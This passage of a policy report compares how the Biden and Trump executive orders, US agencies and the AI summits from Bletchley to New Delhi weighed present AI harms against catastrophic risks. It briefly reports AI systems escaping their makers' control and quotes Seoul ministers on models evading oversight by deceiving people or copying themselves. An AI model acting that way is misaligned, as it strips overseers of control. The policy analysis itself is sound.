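or about 12 days. Real training runs never reach full speed, and at 40% of capacity the same job would take 29 days. So in 2023 the threshold meant roughly a month's work for one of the largest computing facilities in the world.

The Center for AI Safety described the threshold as significantly higher than the computing used for GPT-4, so the chatbots in use when Biden signed the order most likely fell below it. The duty applied to the next generation of models. This fits the White House's aim of learning about risks early, but it also means the duty had little to do with systems already causing harm.

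The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A reportable cluster running at full speed would pass it in under 17 minutes, and training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had already taken about three times as many operations. The order does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that a small model trained on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen even if it could not write a sentence. The drafting is slightly awkward, because a biological model could pass the threshold without having the tens of billions of parameters that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires. The interim reporting rule would then cover a model that did not meet the definition.

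Computing is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models that matter. The order allowed for this by telling the Commerce Secretary to update the criteria regularly. Jeff Amico objected on principle, in a post quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason, that the order treated computing, "an inherently neutral technology", as a dangerous resource. But passing the threshold triggered a report and did not limit how much computing anyone could use.

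Other provisions concerned cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The Commerce Secretary had to propose regulations requiring them to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The president based these provisions on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The companies would have no duty to do either until the department issued final rules.

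### Who had to act on present harms

Most of the order concerned officials. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 50 federal bodies that it gave tasks. On present harms, however, the order could often only encourage the officials who mattered most, because its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, which Congress has partly shielded from the president's control. These include the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues consumer fraud, the Federal Communications Commission, which deals with scam calls, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lending.

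For example, a single sentence on tenant screening says that the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on how tenant-screening software may break housing and credit-reporting laws, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so.

The table compares the main provisions that could affect companies.

| Provision | Kind of harm | Who had a binding duty | Effect on companies |
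|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models | Catastrophic | Commerce Department | Duty to report, once the department imposed it |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Shared | Commerce Department | Duty to report, if proposed rules became final |
| Screening of DNA orders | Catastrophic | White House science office and agencies that fund research | Encouragement, with federally funded buyers as the incentive |
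| Security of critical infrastructure | Shared | Homeland Security Department and others | Guidelines, with mandatory rules possible later |
| Tenant screening and housing advertisements | Present | Housing Department | Guidance on existing law |
| Bias in mortgage lending | Present | Nobody | None unless independent regulators acted |
| AI in hiring by federal contractors | Present | Labor Department | Guidance on nondiscrimination |
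| Treatment of workers by employers | Present | Labor Department | Voluntary principles and best practices |
| The government's own use of AI | Present | Budget office, then agencies | Conditions in government contracts |

The order's provisions on workers were among its weakest. The Labor Secretary had 180 days to publish principles for employers on matters such as job losses, pay and surveillance, but agencies then had only to "consider" encouraging adoption of the principles. The order was firmer about pay but restated existing law. It required the secretary to issue guidance saying that employers who use AI to monitor or assist their staff must still pay them for all the hours they work.

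On civil rights, the Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction, and to recommend safeguards. The order banned none of these uses. It was more specific about welfare, giving the health department 180 days to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use in its benefit programmes. The plan had to cover appeals to a human reviewer and regular checks for unjust denials. The Agriculture Secretary had to issue similar guidance for the department's own programmes. These clauses deal with the kind of failure that ruined families in the Dutch benefits scandal, though they would have given state governments plans and guidance rather than new rules.

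The consumer section had a similar mix. The health department had to set up a task force on AI and work out how to assess the quality of AI tools in medicine, and the education department had to write guidance on safe and nondiscriminatory use in schools. Fraud came first in the order's opening list of harms, but the order mainly encouraged independent regulators to deal with it. The privacy section was about the government's own purchases of personal data and about research into technologies that protect privacy. It did not limit the data companies could collect.

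### The rules for the government's own AI

The strongest provision on present harms is in section 10. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The guidance had to set mandatory minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, an agency would have to consult the public, check the quality of the data, assess and reduce discrimination, tell people about its use of AI, keep monitoring the system, and offer human consideration and a remedy to people harmed by a decision. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer.

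These duties were more demanding than the one on developers, because agencies had to change how they worked rather than just report what they knew. They also mattered to many people, since federal agencies decide on benefits, visas and much else. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, pointed out in the coalition's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) that the government is among the largest consumers of AI products. The duties would also affect its vendors, because OMB had to bring contracts into line with the guidance.

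The rules did not cover AI in national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum. They also did not protect someone rejected by a private landlord's software. The order created no right enforceable in court, so a person harmed by an agency that ignored the practices could not sue under it.

Present harms account for 33 of the 60 provisions about harm in Public Citizen's list. They were not the topic of most of the order as a whole, because nearly half its tasks were about neither present nor catastrophic harm. The only direct duty it placed on AI developers concerned advanced models.

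Only one provision of Executive Order 14110 ordered the government to impose a new duty on companies because they were developing AI. That duty was indirect, since the order bound the Commerce Secretary, who then had to require the companies to report. Similarly, OMB had to act before agencies had minimum practices to follow. The companies' reports did not have to be limited to catastrophic risks, because NIST's guidance on red-teaming could have added tests for discriminatory outputs.

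However, older laws against discrimination already applied to companies that used AI, so the missing duties do not show that the White House cared less about present harms. No comparable federal law required a developer to tell the government that it was training a model that might help make a weapon. The president also had an old defence statute that could reach AI developers, while independent regulators held many of the powers over banks and consumer fraud. Still, nothing in the order made a private employer outside government contracting test its hiring software for bias, and only Congress or the regulators could close most of that gap.

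### How people reacted in 2023

Civil-rights groups mostly welcomed the order. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had written to the White House earlier that year asking for civil-rights measures, was "gratified" that the administration had taken its community's concerns seriously. It also asked Congress for a comprehensive civil-rights law that would cover unintentional harm to groups. Alondra Nelson, who had signed the June counter-statement on present harms and was by then advising the coalition, praised the order's "careful attention" to rights. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called it a bold step against automated bias.

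The civil rights groups' main complaint was about police use of AI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the order a meaningful step but said it did too little about harmful uses of AI in law enforcement, such as discriminatory facial recognition. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, acknowledged that the order dealt with existing harms but doubted that it would make anyone safer, particularly from law enforcement agencies. Neither the Leadership Conference nor the Lawyers' Committee objected to the space given to weapons or advanced models. This is some evidence against the distraction argument, although both groups had just got much of what they asked for and so had little reason to object to the rest of the order.

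Safety researchers were also pleased, for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety spent most of its summary on the reporting duty, computing clusters and DNA screening, and mentioned civil rights only in a closing list of other topics. The Leadership Conference's statement does not mention weapons. The center still wanted binding rules to stop companies from releasing unsafe systems. Five days before the signing, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had asked congressional leaders in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) for measures against both current and future harms, but the order contained no licensing system for AI developers.

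The day after the signing, the White House (2023) published a page of favourable comments. They were selected, but they show how widely the order appealed. Randi Weingarten, president of a teachers' union, praised it as a response to the "existential threat posed by AI". Dan Correa, head of the Federation of American Scientists, also praised it but said his organisation did not think AI posed that kind of threat. An order devoted only to catastrophic risk would probably have lost Correa's support.

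The large AI companies sounded relaxed about the order. On the same page, Brad Smith of Microsoft called it "another critical step forward" and noted that it built on companies' voluntary commitments. Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was confident that the company's existing practices would fit the order's principles. The US Chamber of Commerce praised its measures on skilled workers, coordination within government and faster standards. This suggests that the companies did not expect the reporting duty to burden them much, which is consistent with how little it required beyond disclosure.

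Other parts of the industry were hostile. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the order dangerous for American leadership and "ripe for legal action", according to The CyberWire's *The Bletchley Declaration follows the US executive order on artificial intelligence*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried more about the many vague instructions to agencies than about the duty on developers, and feared those instructions could bring AI "death by a thousand cuts". On this view, the provisions on present harms were the greater burden, because dozens of agencies might each turn guidance into regulation. Reason, which quoted Thierer, added that it was unclear how the government would enforce the order and that a new president could cancel it.

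## What agencies carried out under Executive Order 14110, and what outlived its repeal

According to the White House, agencies completed everything the order required on time. In January 2024, the White House (2024) reported that they had finished every task due within 90 days. That July, it made the same claim about the 270-day tasks in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In its one-year report, published on 30 October, the White House (2024) counted more than a hundred completed actions.

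These reports put completion at 100% for both present harms and catastrophic risks. They deserve some scepticism, because the White House was assessing its own president's order and published the last report six days before an election. Stanford HAI's researchers had been able to confirm only about half of the first completions the White House claimed. At least one action was also late, although the work was described as "on schedule". The Labor Department had until 27 April 2024 to publish principles and best practices for employers, but it published the principles in mid-May and the best practices in October. The delay probably did workers little harm.

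GAO independently checked only a small part of the order. Its *Artificial Intelligence* covers 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024 and reports that agencies fully implemented all of them. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, called it "a good news report" and said that GAO, unusually, had no recommendations. All 13 requirements concerned management and hiring, so they belong in the "other" category. The audit is good evidence that agencies took the order seriously, but it doesn't show which kind of harm they took more seriously.

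The one-year report lists ten main results under safety and security, and seven under workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. Two of the ten, on labelling AI-made content and on sexual deepfakes, concern present harms, so the two agendas have roughly the same number of results. The results differ more in what they required people to do than in number.

### The AI Safety Institute and the reporting rule

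An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute at the British summit in November 2023, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. The order does not mention the institute, but the institute took on much of the work on advanced models that the order had given to NIST. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum on national security gave the institute a formal charter and a central role in the government's testing of advanced models.

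The best-known federal office for catastrophic risk had little money for such a large role. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the same yearly figure two years later, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The White House's one-year report mentions a $23 million National Science Foundation programme for sharing data without exposing private information, but that sum covers the whole programme rather than a single year, so the comparison is loose.

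In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute could tell a company what it had found and suggest changes, but it could not delay a release. Together with the British institute, it published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and the ability to do software and AI development, but not whether a model treated job applicants or tenants unfairly. Although the order's testing provision covered both present and catastrophic risks, the first tests were mostly about catastrophic ones.

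Within months, the Commerce Department required developers to report the information specified in the order, and companies did so, according to the one-year report.

The department did not propose a permanent rule until September 2024. The proposal would have required quarterly reports from companies that were training a model above the order's computing threshold, or planned to within six months, and from owners of the largest computing clusters. Quarterly reports would have been more useful than occasional ones because a developer can start and finish a large training run within a few months. The department had only about four months to collect comments, answer them and publish a final rule before President Biden left office, and it did not finish in time.

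### M-24-10 and the guidance on present harms

The order's main result on present harms was M-24-10, a memo that the Office of Management and Budget published on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline. It applied to federal agencies' own AI and divided the uses that needed care into two groups. "Safety-impacting" uses could affect things such as human life or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" uses could affect civil rights, privacy or access to services such as housing, credit and benefits.

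For either group, an agency had to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation, monitor the system and train the staff who used it. For rights-impacting uses, the memo also turned the order's list of protections into detailed duties, including checking for discrimination, notifying people of adverse decisions and offering them an appeal to a human. People could also opt out where practicable. When the White House announced the memo, it promised that air travellers could decline facial recognition at security without losing their place in the queue.

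Agencies had to follow these practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. They could apply for an extension of up to a year, and their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

For organisations outside the federal government, agencies mostly produced guidance. The Labor Department's principles for employers were voluntary, and two further documents explained how existing labour law applied to federal contractors and other employers that used AI. The housing department explained that the ban on housing discrimination covers tenant-screening software and targeted advertisements. The agriculture and health departments advised state and local governments on automated systems in benefit programmes. Axios (2024) also reports two results from around the order's first anniversary: Attorney General Merrick Garland's report to the president on AI in criminal justice, and a health department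 programme to record clinical errors caused by AI.

Guidance of this kind can matter, because a landlord who hears from the housing department that a screening tool may break the law has a reason to question the vendor. But the guidance doesn't change the landlord's legal duties, and a later administration can withdraw guidance much more easily than a regulation.

The one-year report includes some real regulations on present harms. One requires health care providers to look for and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use on patients. Another requires makers of certified health record software to disclose how their predictive algorithms work. A third sets standards for algorithms that value homes. But none of the three began with the order. The health department had proposed the first in 2022 and the second in April 2023, and the rule on home valuations carried out a law that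 Congress passed in 2010. The order may have sped them up or encouraged officials to finish them, but crediting them entirely to the order would overstate how forcefully it acted on present harms.

### One document that listed both kinds of risk

On 26 July 2024, the last day of the 270 the order allowed, NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, usually called AI 600-1. It is a companion to the agency's general AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

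The guide names 12 risks:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, where a system confidently states something false;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- loss of data privacy;
- damage to the environment;
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform;
- people trusting, or becoming attached to, AI systems in unhealthy ways;
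- damage to information integrity, for example through disinformation;
- weaknesses in information security, including easier cyberattacks;
- infringement of intellectual property;
- obscene or abusive content, such as sexual deepfakes;
- poorly understood components from suppliers.

Nine of NIST's 12 risk categories are present harms, one is catastrophic, information security is shared between the two, and the last fits none of these codes. Weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical. Present harms make up 75% of the categories and catastrophic risks 8%, but counting categories is a coarse measure of emphasis, and the list includes a serious entry on engineered pandemics.

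NIST's guide has no category for loss of control. NIST explained that it had limited the guide to risks already supported by evidence and had left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule is reasonable for a guide that a company might use immediately, but it tilts the list heavily towards present harms, since there is little evidence about catastrophes that have not happened.

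About 200 suggested actions follow, all of them voluntary. Many cover both present and catastrophic risks, because testing before release, recording incidents and checking suppliers can reveal both a biased model and one that gives dangerous advice about pathogens. Separately, the AI Safety Institute wrote guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The one-year report lists this guidance among the frameworks that the institute and NIST had "published", but it was a draft for public comment.

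### The repeal and the reasons given for it

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This cancelled its instructions to agencies, but finished guidance and regulations stayed in place until an agency withdrew or changed them.

Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, directed officials to review everything done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. It also gave the budget office 60 days to revise M-24-10 and called for an action plan within 180 days.

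The administration has given two main reasons for the change. One is that regulation slows an industry in which the United States leads. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful" and contrasts their "top-down regulatory approach" with partnership. This description fits some of the policies better than others. M-24-10 was certainly top-down, but it was addressed to government agencies. Developers mainly had to disclose information. The criticism probably reflects a worry about what agencies might do next, which Adam Thierer had raised in 2023.

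The other reason is ideological. Order 14179 called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and a July 2025 order barred agencies from buying models that have them. The administration holds that some measures against bias distort a model's output. A December 2025 order against differing state laws used Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example, and suggested that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. Supporters of such laws would reply that an accurate prediction can still be unfair if it reproduces past discrimination, as happened with the hospital algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for need. This dispute is about whether some of these present harms are harms at all, and has little to do with how urgent they are compared with catastrophe.

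The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined both reasons with a continued interest in security. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. These subjects correspond roughly to three of the 12 risks in the framework's companion guide to generative AI: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental damage. The plan did not ask NIST to remove anything about weapons, and it called on the government to test frontier models for national security risks, fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

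According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, most of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen progress by summer 2026. This is not directly comparable to the Biden White House's claims of completion, because progress is a weaker test.

### The institute under two new names

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's new instructions still included much of the institute's work. It was to agree on voluntary tests with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and other dangers.

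Safety testing continued after the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, although the new name dropped the word "safety". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI evaluates major developers' models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and traces the process back to the Biden administration. The institute's published tests had never dealt much with discrimination, so there was little of that work to cut.

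The centre's condition got worse in 2026. According to a November Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, the government hired a new director in April and fired the person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI was among those asking for more money and support for the centre.

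On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government with "super intelligence", as announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Control of the centre was also moving. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre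 more prominence and perhaps more money. Either is possible, but outsiders will struggle to tell which has happened while the centre publishes nothing.

### The orders and promises of 2026

For the first sixteen months of Trump's term, federal policy on advanced models consisted mostly of CAISI's agreements and the Action Plan's recommendations. Then models became much better at breaking into computers. The law firm A&O Shearman describes months of debate between administration officials who worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and others who feared that safety reviews would hold back innovation. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and others in the industry, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

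The version signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, gives officials nine tasks, all about cybersecurity, and eight have deadlines of 30 or 60 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires officials to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

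The order uses the word "may" because the arrangement is voluntary, and it states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Biden's order required developers to disclose their plans but didn't give the government a model to test. Under Trump's order, the government can get early access to the model itself, which is more useful, but only if the developer agrees.

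Trump's order also covers fewer risks than Biden's did. Its definition of a covered frontier model includes only cyber capabilities, while Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model also included weapons and loss of control. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside Trump's definition, although CAISI's separate agreements might still cover it.

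The order also addresses present risks. It directs help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which criminals already attack, and tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Under the coding used for the Biden order, most of it would count as "shared" because it deals with computer security in general. It has no provision on discrimination, wrongful denial of benefits or the treatment of workers.

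Outsiders cannot fully check what officials did with it. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The measurement process is classified by design. There are good reasons to keep a list of dangerous hacking tests secret, but fewer to withhold the terms on which companies submit their models.

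Loss of control entered federal policy separately, through a voluntary accord that Trump announced on 29 September after meeting the heads of the large AI companies. The meeting followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The accord's main promises are strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee of each company's board to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

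The accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it can't be enforced in court. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

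On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force reports to the president and the chief of staff. It is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead and to protect the interests of all Americans, a task broad enough to cover almost any harm.

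The choice of an intelligence chief as leader suggests that the force will give more attention to security than to present harms, though Ferguson's presence and a promise to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations suggest that present harms might get some. By 8 November the president had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from a council of science advisers, but neither step gave anyone outside government a duty.

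### What was left of the work on civil rights

M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, came out on 3 April 2025, ten days late. It kept many of the earlier memo's safeguards, although GAO describes it and a second new memo as guidance for accelerating the use and purchase of AI.

M-25-21 merges the two old groups into one, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, privacy, health, or access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who run them and provide human oversight. People affected should have a chance to seek human review and to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were then to stop using any system that fell short, although their chief AI officers can still grant waivers.

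Agencies no longer have separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it, or duties to notify people after an adverse decision and let them opt out where practicable. Someone whose disability claim an AI system helped to reject could still appeal, but might never learn that AI had been involved. The agency would have no specific duty to check whether the system rejected people from one group more often than from another, although general civil-rights law would still apply to it.

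Guidance for private organisations fared worse. On 21 January 2025 Trump revoked the 1965 order on equal employment by federal contractors, which was the main basis for the Labor Department's advice to contractors on AI and hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its AI material from its website the same month. In September the housing department withdrew its guidance on tenant screening and digital advertising.

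The largest loss came from outside AI policy. In April 2025 the president told agencies to stop giving priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. Discrimination by algorithm usually takes this form, because developers rarely write prejudice into software on purpose. The statutes remain, and individuals can still sue under some of them, but a person who cannot see inside a company's software is in a weak position without an agency to investigate.

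Federal protection against one present harm, sexual deepfakes, is stronger now than it was under Order 14110. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Under Biden, the White House had obtained only voluntary commitments on the subject from AI developers and money for a victims' helpline.

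### Whether the security half lasted longer

The table shows what happened to the order's main results.

| Result of the order | Kind of harm | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Catastrophic | Commerce never finalised the rule |
| Tests of new models | Mostly catastrophic | Continue by voluntary agreement |
| Screening of DNA orders | Catastrophic | Trump ordered a new framework, which missed its deadline |
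| Safeguards for government AI | Present | Continue as binding duties, without the specific checks for discrimination |
| Advice to contractors on hiring | Present | Lost its main legal basis |
| Guidance on housing | Present | The department withdrew it |
| Health care regulation on biased tools | Present | The repeal left it in place |

The Biden White House finished a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA in 2024. Starting in 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by the end of August. The delay left laboratories and suppliers unsure which rules applied, but it does not indicate that the administration opposed screening. The administration had said it wanted stricter and more enforceable screening, and the Action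 Plan repeated this in July.

The security half kept its institution, its testing agreements and the president's attention, and gained a new order in 2026. It lost the legal duty on developers, which safety researchers had valued most in 2023. The civil-rights half lost most of its guidance and much of the enforcement behind it, but kept a binding set of safeguards for government decisions. Security clearly lasted longer if measured by offices and announcements, but the strongest binding duties that survive are those safeguards, which protect people from present harms.

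On balance the security half did better, mainly because its subject still had support in the White House. The new administration wanted to know what advanced models could do to American computers and regarded much of the work on bias as harmful. Legal form explains some of the remaining differences. The health care regulation outlived the order that the White House had credited for it, whereas the department needed only its own decision to withdraw the housing guidance.

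These events give the distraction argument little support. If concern about catastrophe had pushed civil rights aside, we would expect staff or money to have moved from civil rights work to work on catastrophic risk, or officials to have cited that concern as a reason. The administration gave regulation and ideology as its reasons, and it dropped the reporting duty on frontier developers along with the civil-rights guidance. The testing centre's yearly allocation was still $10 million.

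## Summit declarations and the institutes behind them, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Summit declarations are not binding, so a comparison of the first four AI summits has to rely on their wording and on what governments did afterwards. Between 2023 and 2026, the declarations put less emphasis on catastrophic risk while Britain's AI safety institute focused more on it, although the institute's shift was less complete than its change of name suggested.

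### The dispute over the first summit

Rishi Sunak's government deliberately kept the agenda narrow for the first summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), concentrated on frontier AI, which mostly means general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. The government chose to focus on two kinds of risk from these models, misuse (for example, in biological attacks) and loss of control. It wrote that this was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation. It argued that other bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, were already working on those issues, and that British ministers were dealing with them at home through a white paper on regulation.

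This defence has some merit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some of the existing dialogues mainly covered other aspects of AI governance, so a meeting on frontier models filled a gap. But dividing the work helps people only if the other bodies do their share, and a summit of world leaders gets far more attention than a white paper.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that it was a "missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories thought the guest list favoured large technology companies over the workers and communities that AI affects most. They also thought the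 summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. Millions of people, they wrote, already live with AI's harms, such as being sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

The signatories told Sunak that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations" for managing future ones. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the letter, added that British public bodies were themselves exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions. This was awkward for the hosts, who had left bias partly to their own government to handle. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, similarly told PoliticsHome that global frontier risks should not draw attention away from bias and misinformation at home, and asked ministers to publish an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation.

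Vice President Kamala Harris, a member of an allied government, argued for attention to present harms in a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that people often call AI-made bioweapons and huge cyberattacks "existential" threats. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she then applied the word to a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm ("Is that not existential for him?"), a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to individuals to threats to humanity. A White House briefing archived by The American Presidency Project (2023) listed urging other countries to take this view as one of the speech's three main goals.

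The speech makes a good moral point, since a ruined life matters to the person living it however many others are safe. Its definition of "existential" is less useful. If the word covers both a cancelled health plan and the end of humanity, officials need another word for the second, because extinction is permanent, while an appeals process can restore a wrongly cancelled plan.

Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. That is twenty times the yearly allocation of the US AI Safety Institute, although the foundations' money also had other purposes and she did not say over what period it would be spent.

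### Four texts compared

The table sets the main wording of each summit's texts beside who signed them and what followed.

| Summit | On present harms | On catastrophic risks | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bias, privacy and related issues are "critically important" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | A scientific report, a plan for government testing, more summits |
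| Seoul, May 2024 | "the full spectrum of AI risks" | "severe risks" from help with weapons and from models that "evade human oversight" | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither | A network of institutes, work on risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI | Little emphasis | About 60 signatories, including China. The US and UK declined | Plans for an observatory |
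| New Delhi, February 2026 | No harm named, but support for retraining workers | "potential security aspects" | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Voluntary platforms and guidance |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, acknowledges the civil-society groups' concerns. One paragraph of about 105 words covers human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. The next paragraph, of about 180 words, covers frontier models. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns and calls a better understanding of the risks "especially urgent". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told PoliticsHome that the summit's scope had widened slightly beforehand to include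 misinformation, so the critics may have had some influence.

The difference is larger in what the signatories planned to do. They welcomed the efforts of others on bias and privacy, but their own agenda, at the end of the declaration, is for "addressing frontier AI risk" by building a shared scientific understanding and developing policies based on it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted current harms tackled as energetically and urgently as frontier risks. The summit's main results nevertheless concerned frontier AI. Governments backed a report on advanced AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and several of them agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before release.

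Six months later in Seoul, the signatories described catastrophic risks more precisely. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the leaders' declaration, its annex on safety science and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks by meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by escaping human oversight through deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds above which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

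The ministers adopted Harris's phrase "full spectrum" in their statement but left out the detail behind it. None of the Seoul texts contains the words "bias", "discrimination" or "disinformation". They do support privacy, human rights and remedies for "adverse impacts", and the ministers wanted vulnerable groups to share in AI's benefits. But the Seoul texts offer less to someone denied a loan by an algorithm than the Bletchley Declaration does, even though Seoul's official themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity sound broader than Bletchley's.

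The emphasis changed in Paris, where the leaders' statement was on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI "for People and the Planet". Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that discussion of AI's risks was sidelined, while AI's energy demands received attention. A year later, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted India's summit with the three earlier ones, grouping Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that had stressed frontier risks. Krishnamurthy's account of Paris fits the title of the leaders' statement better.

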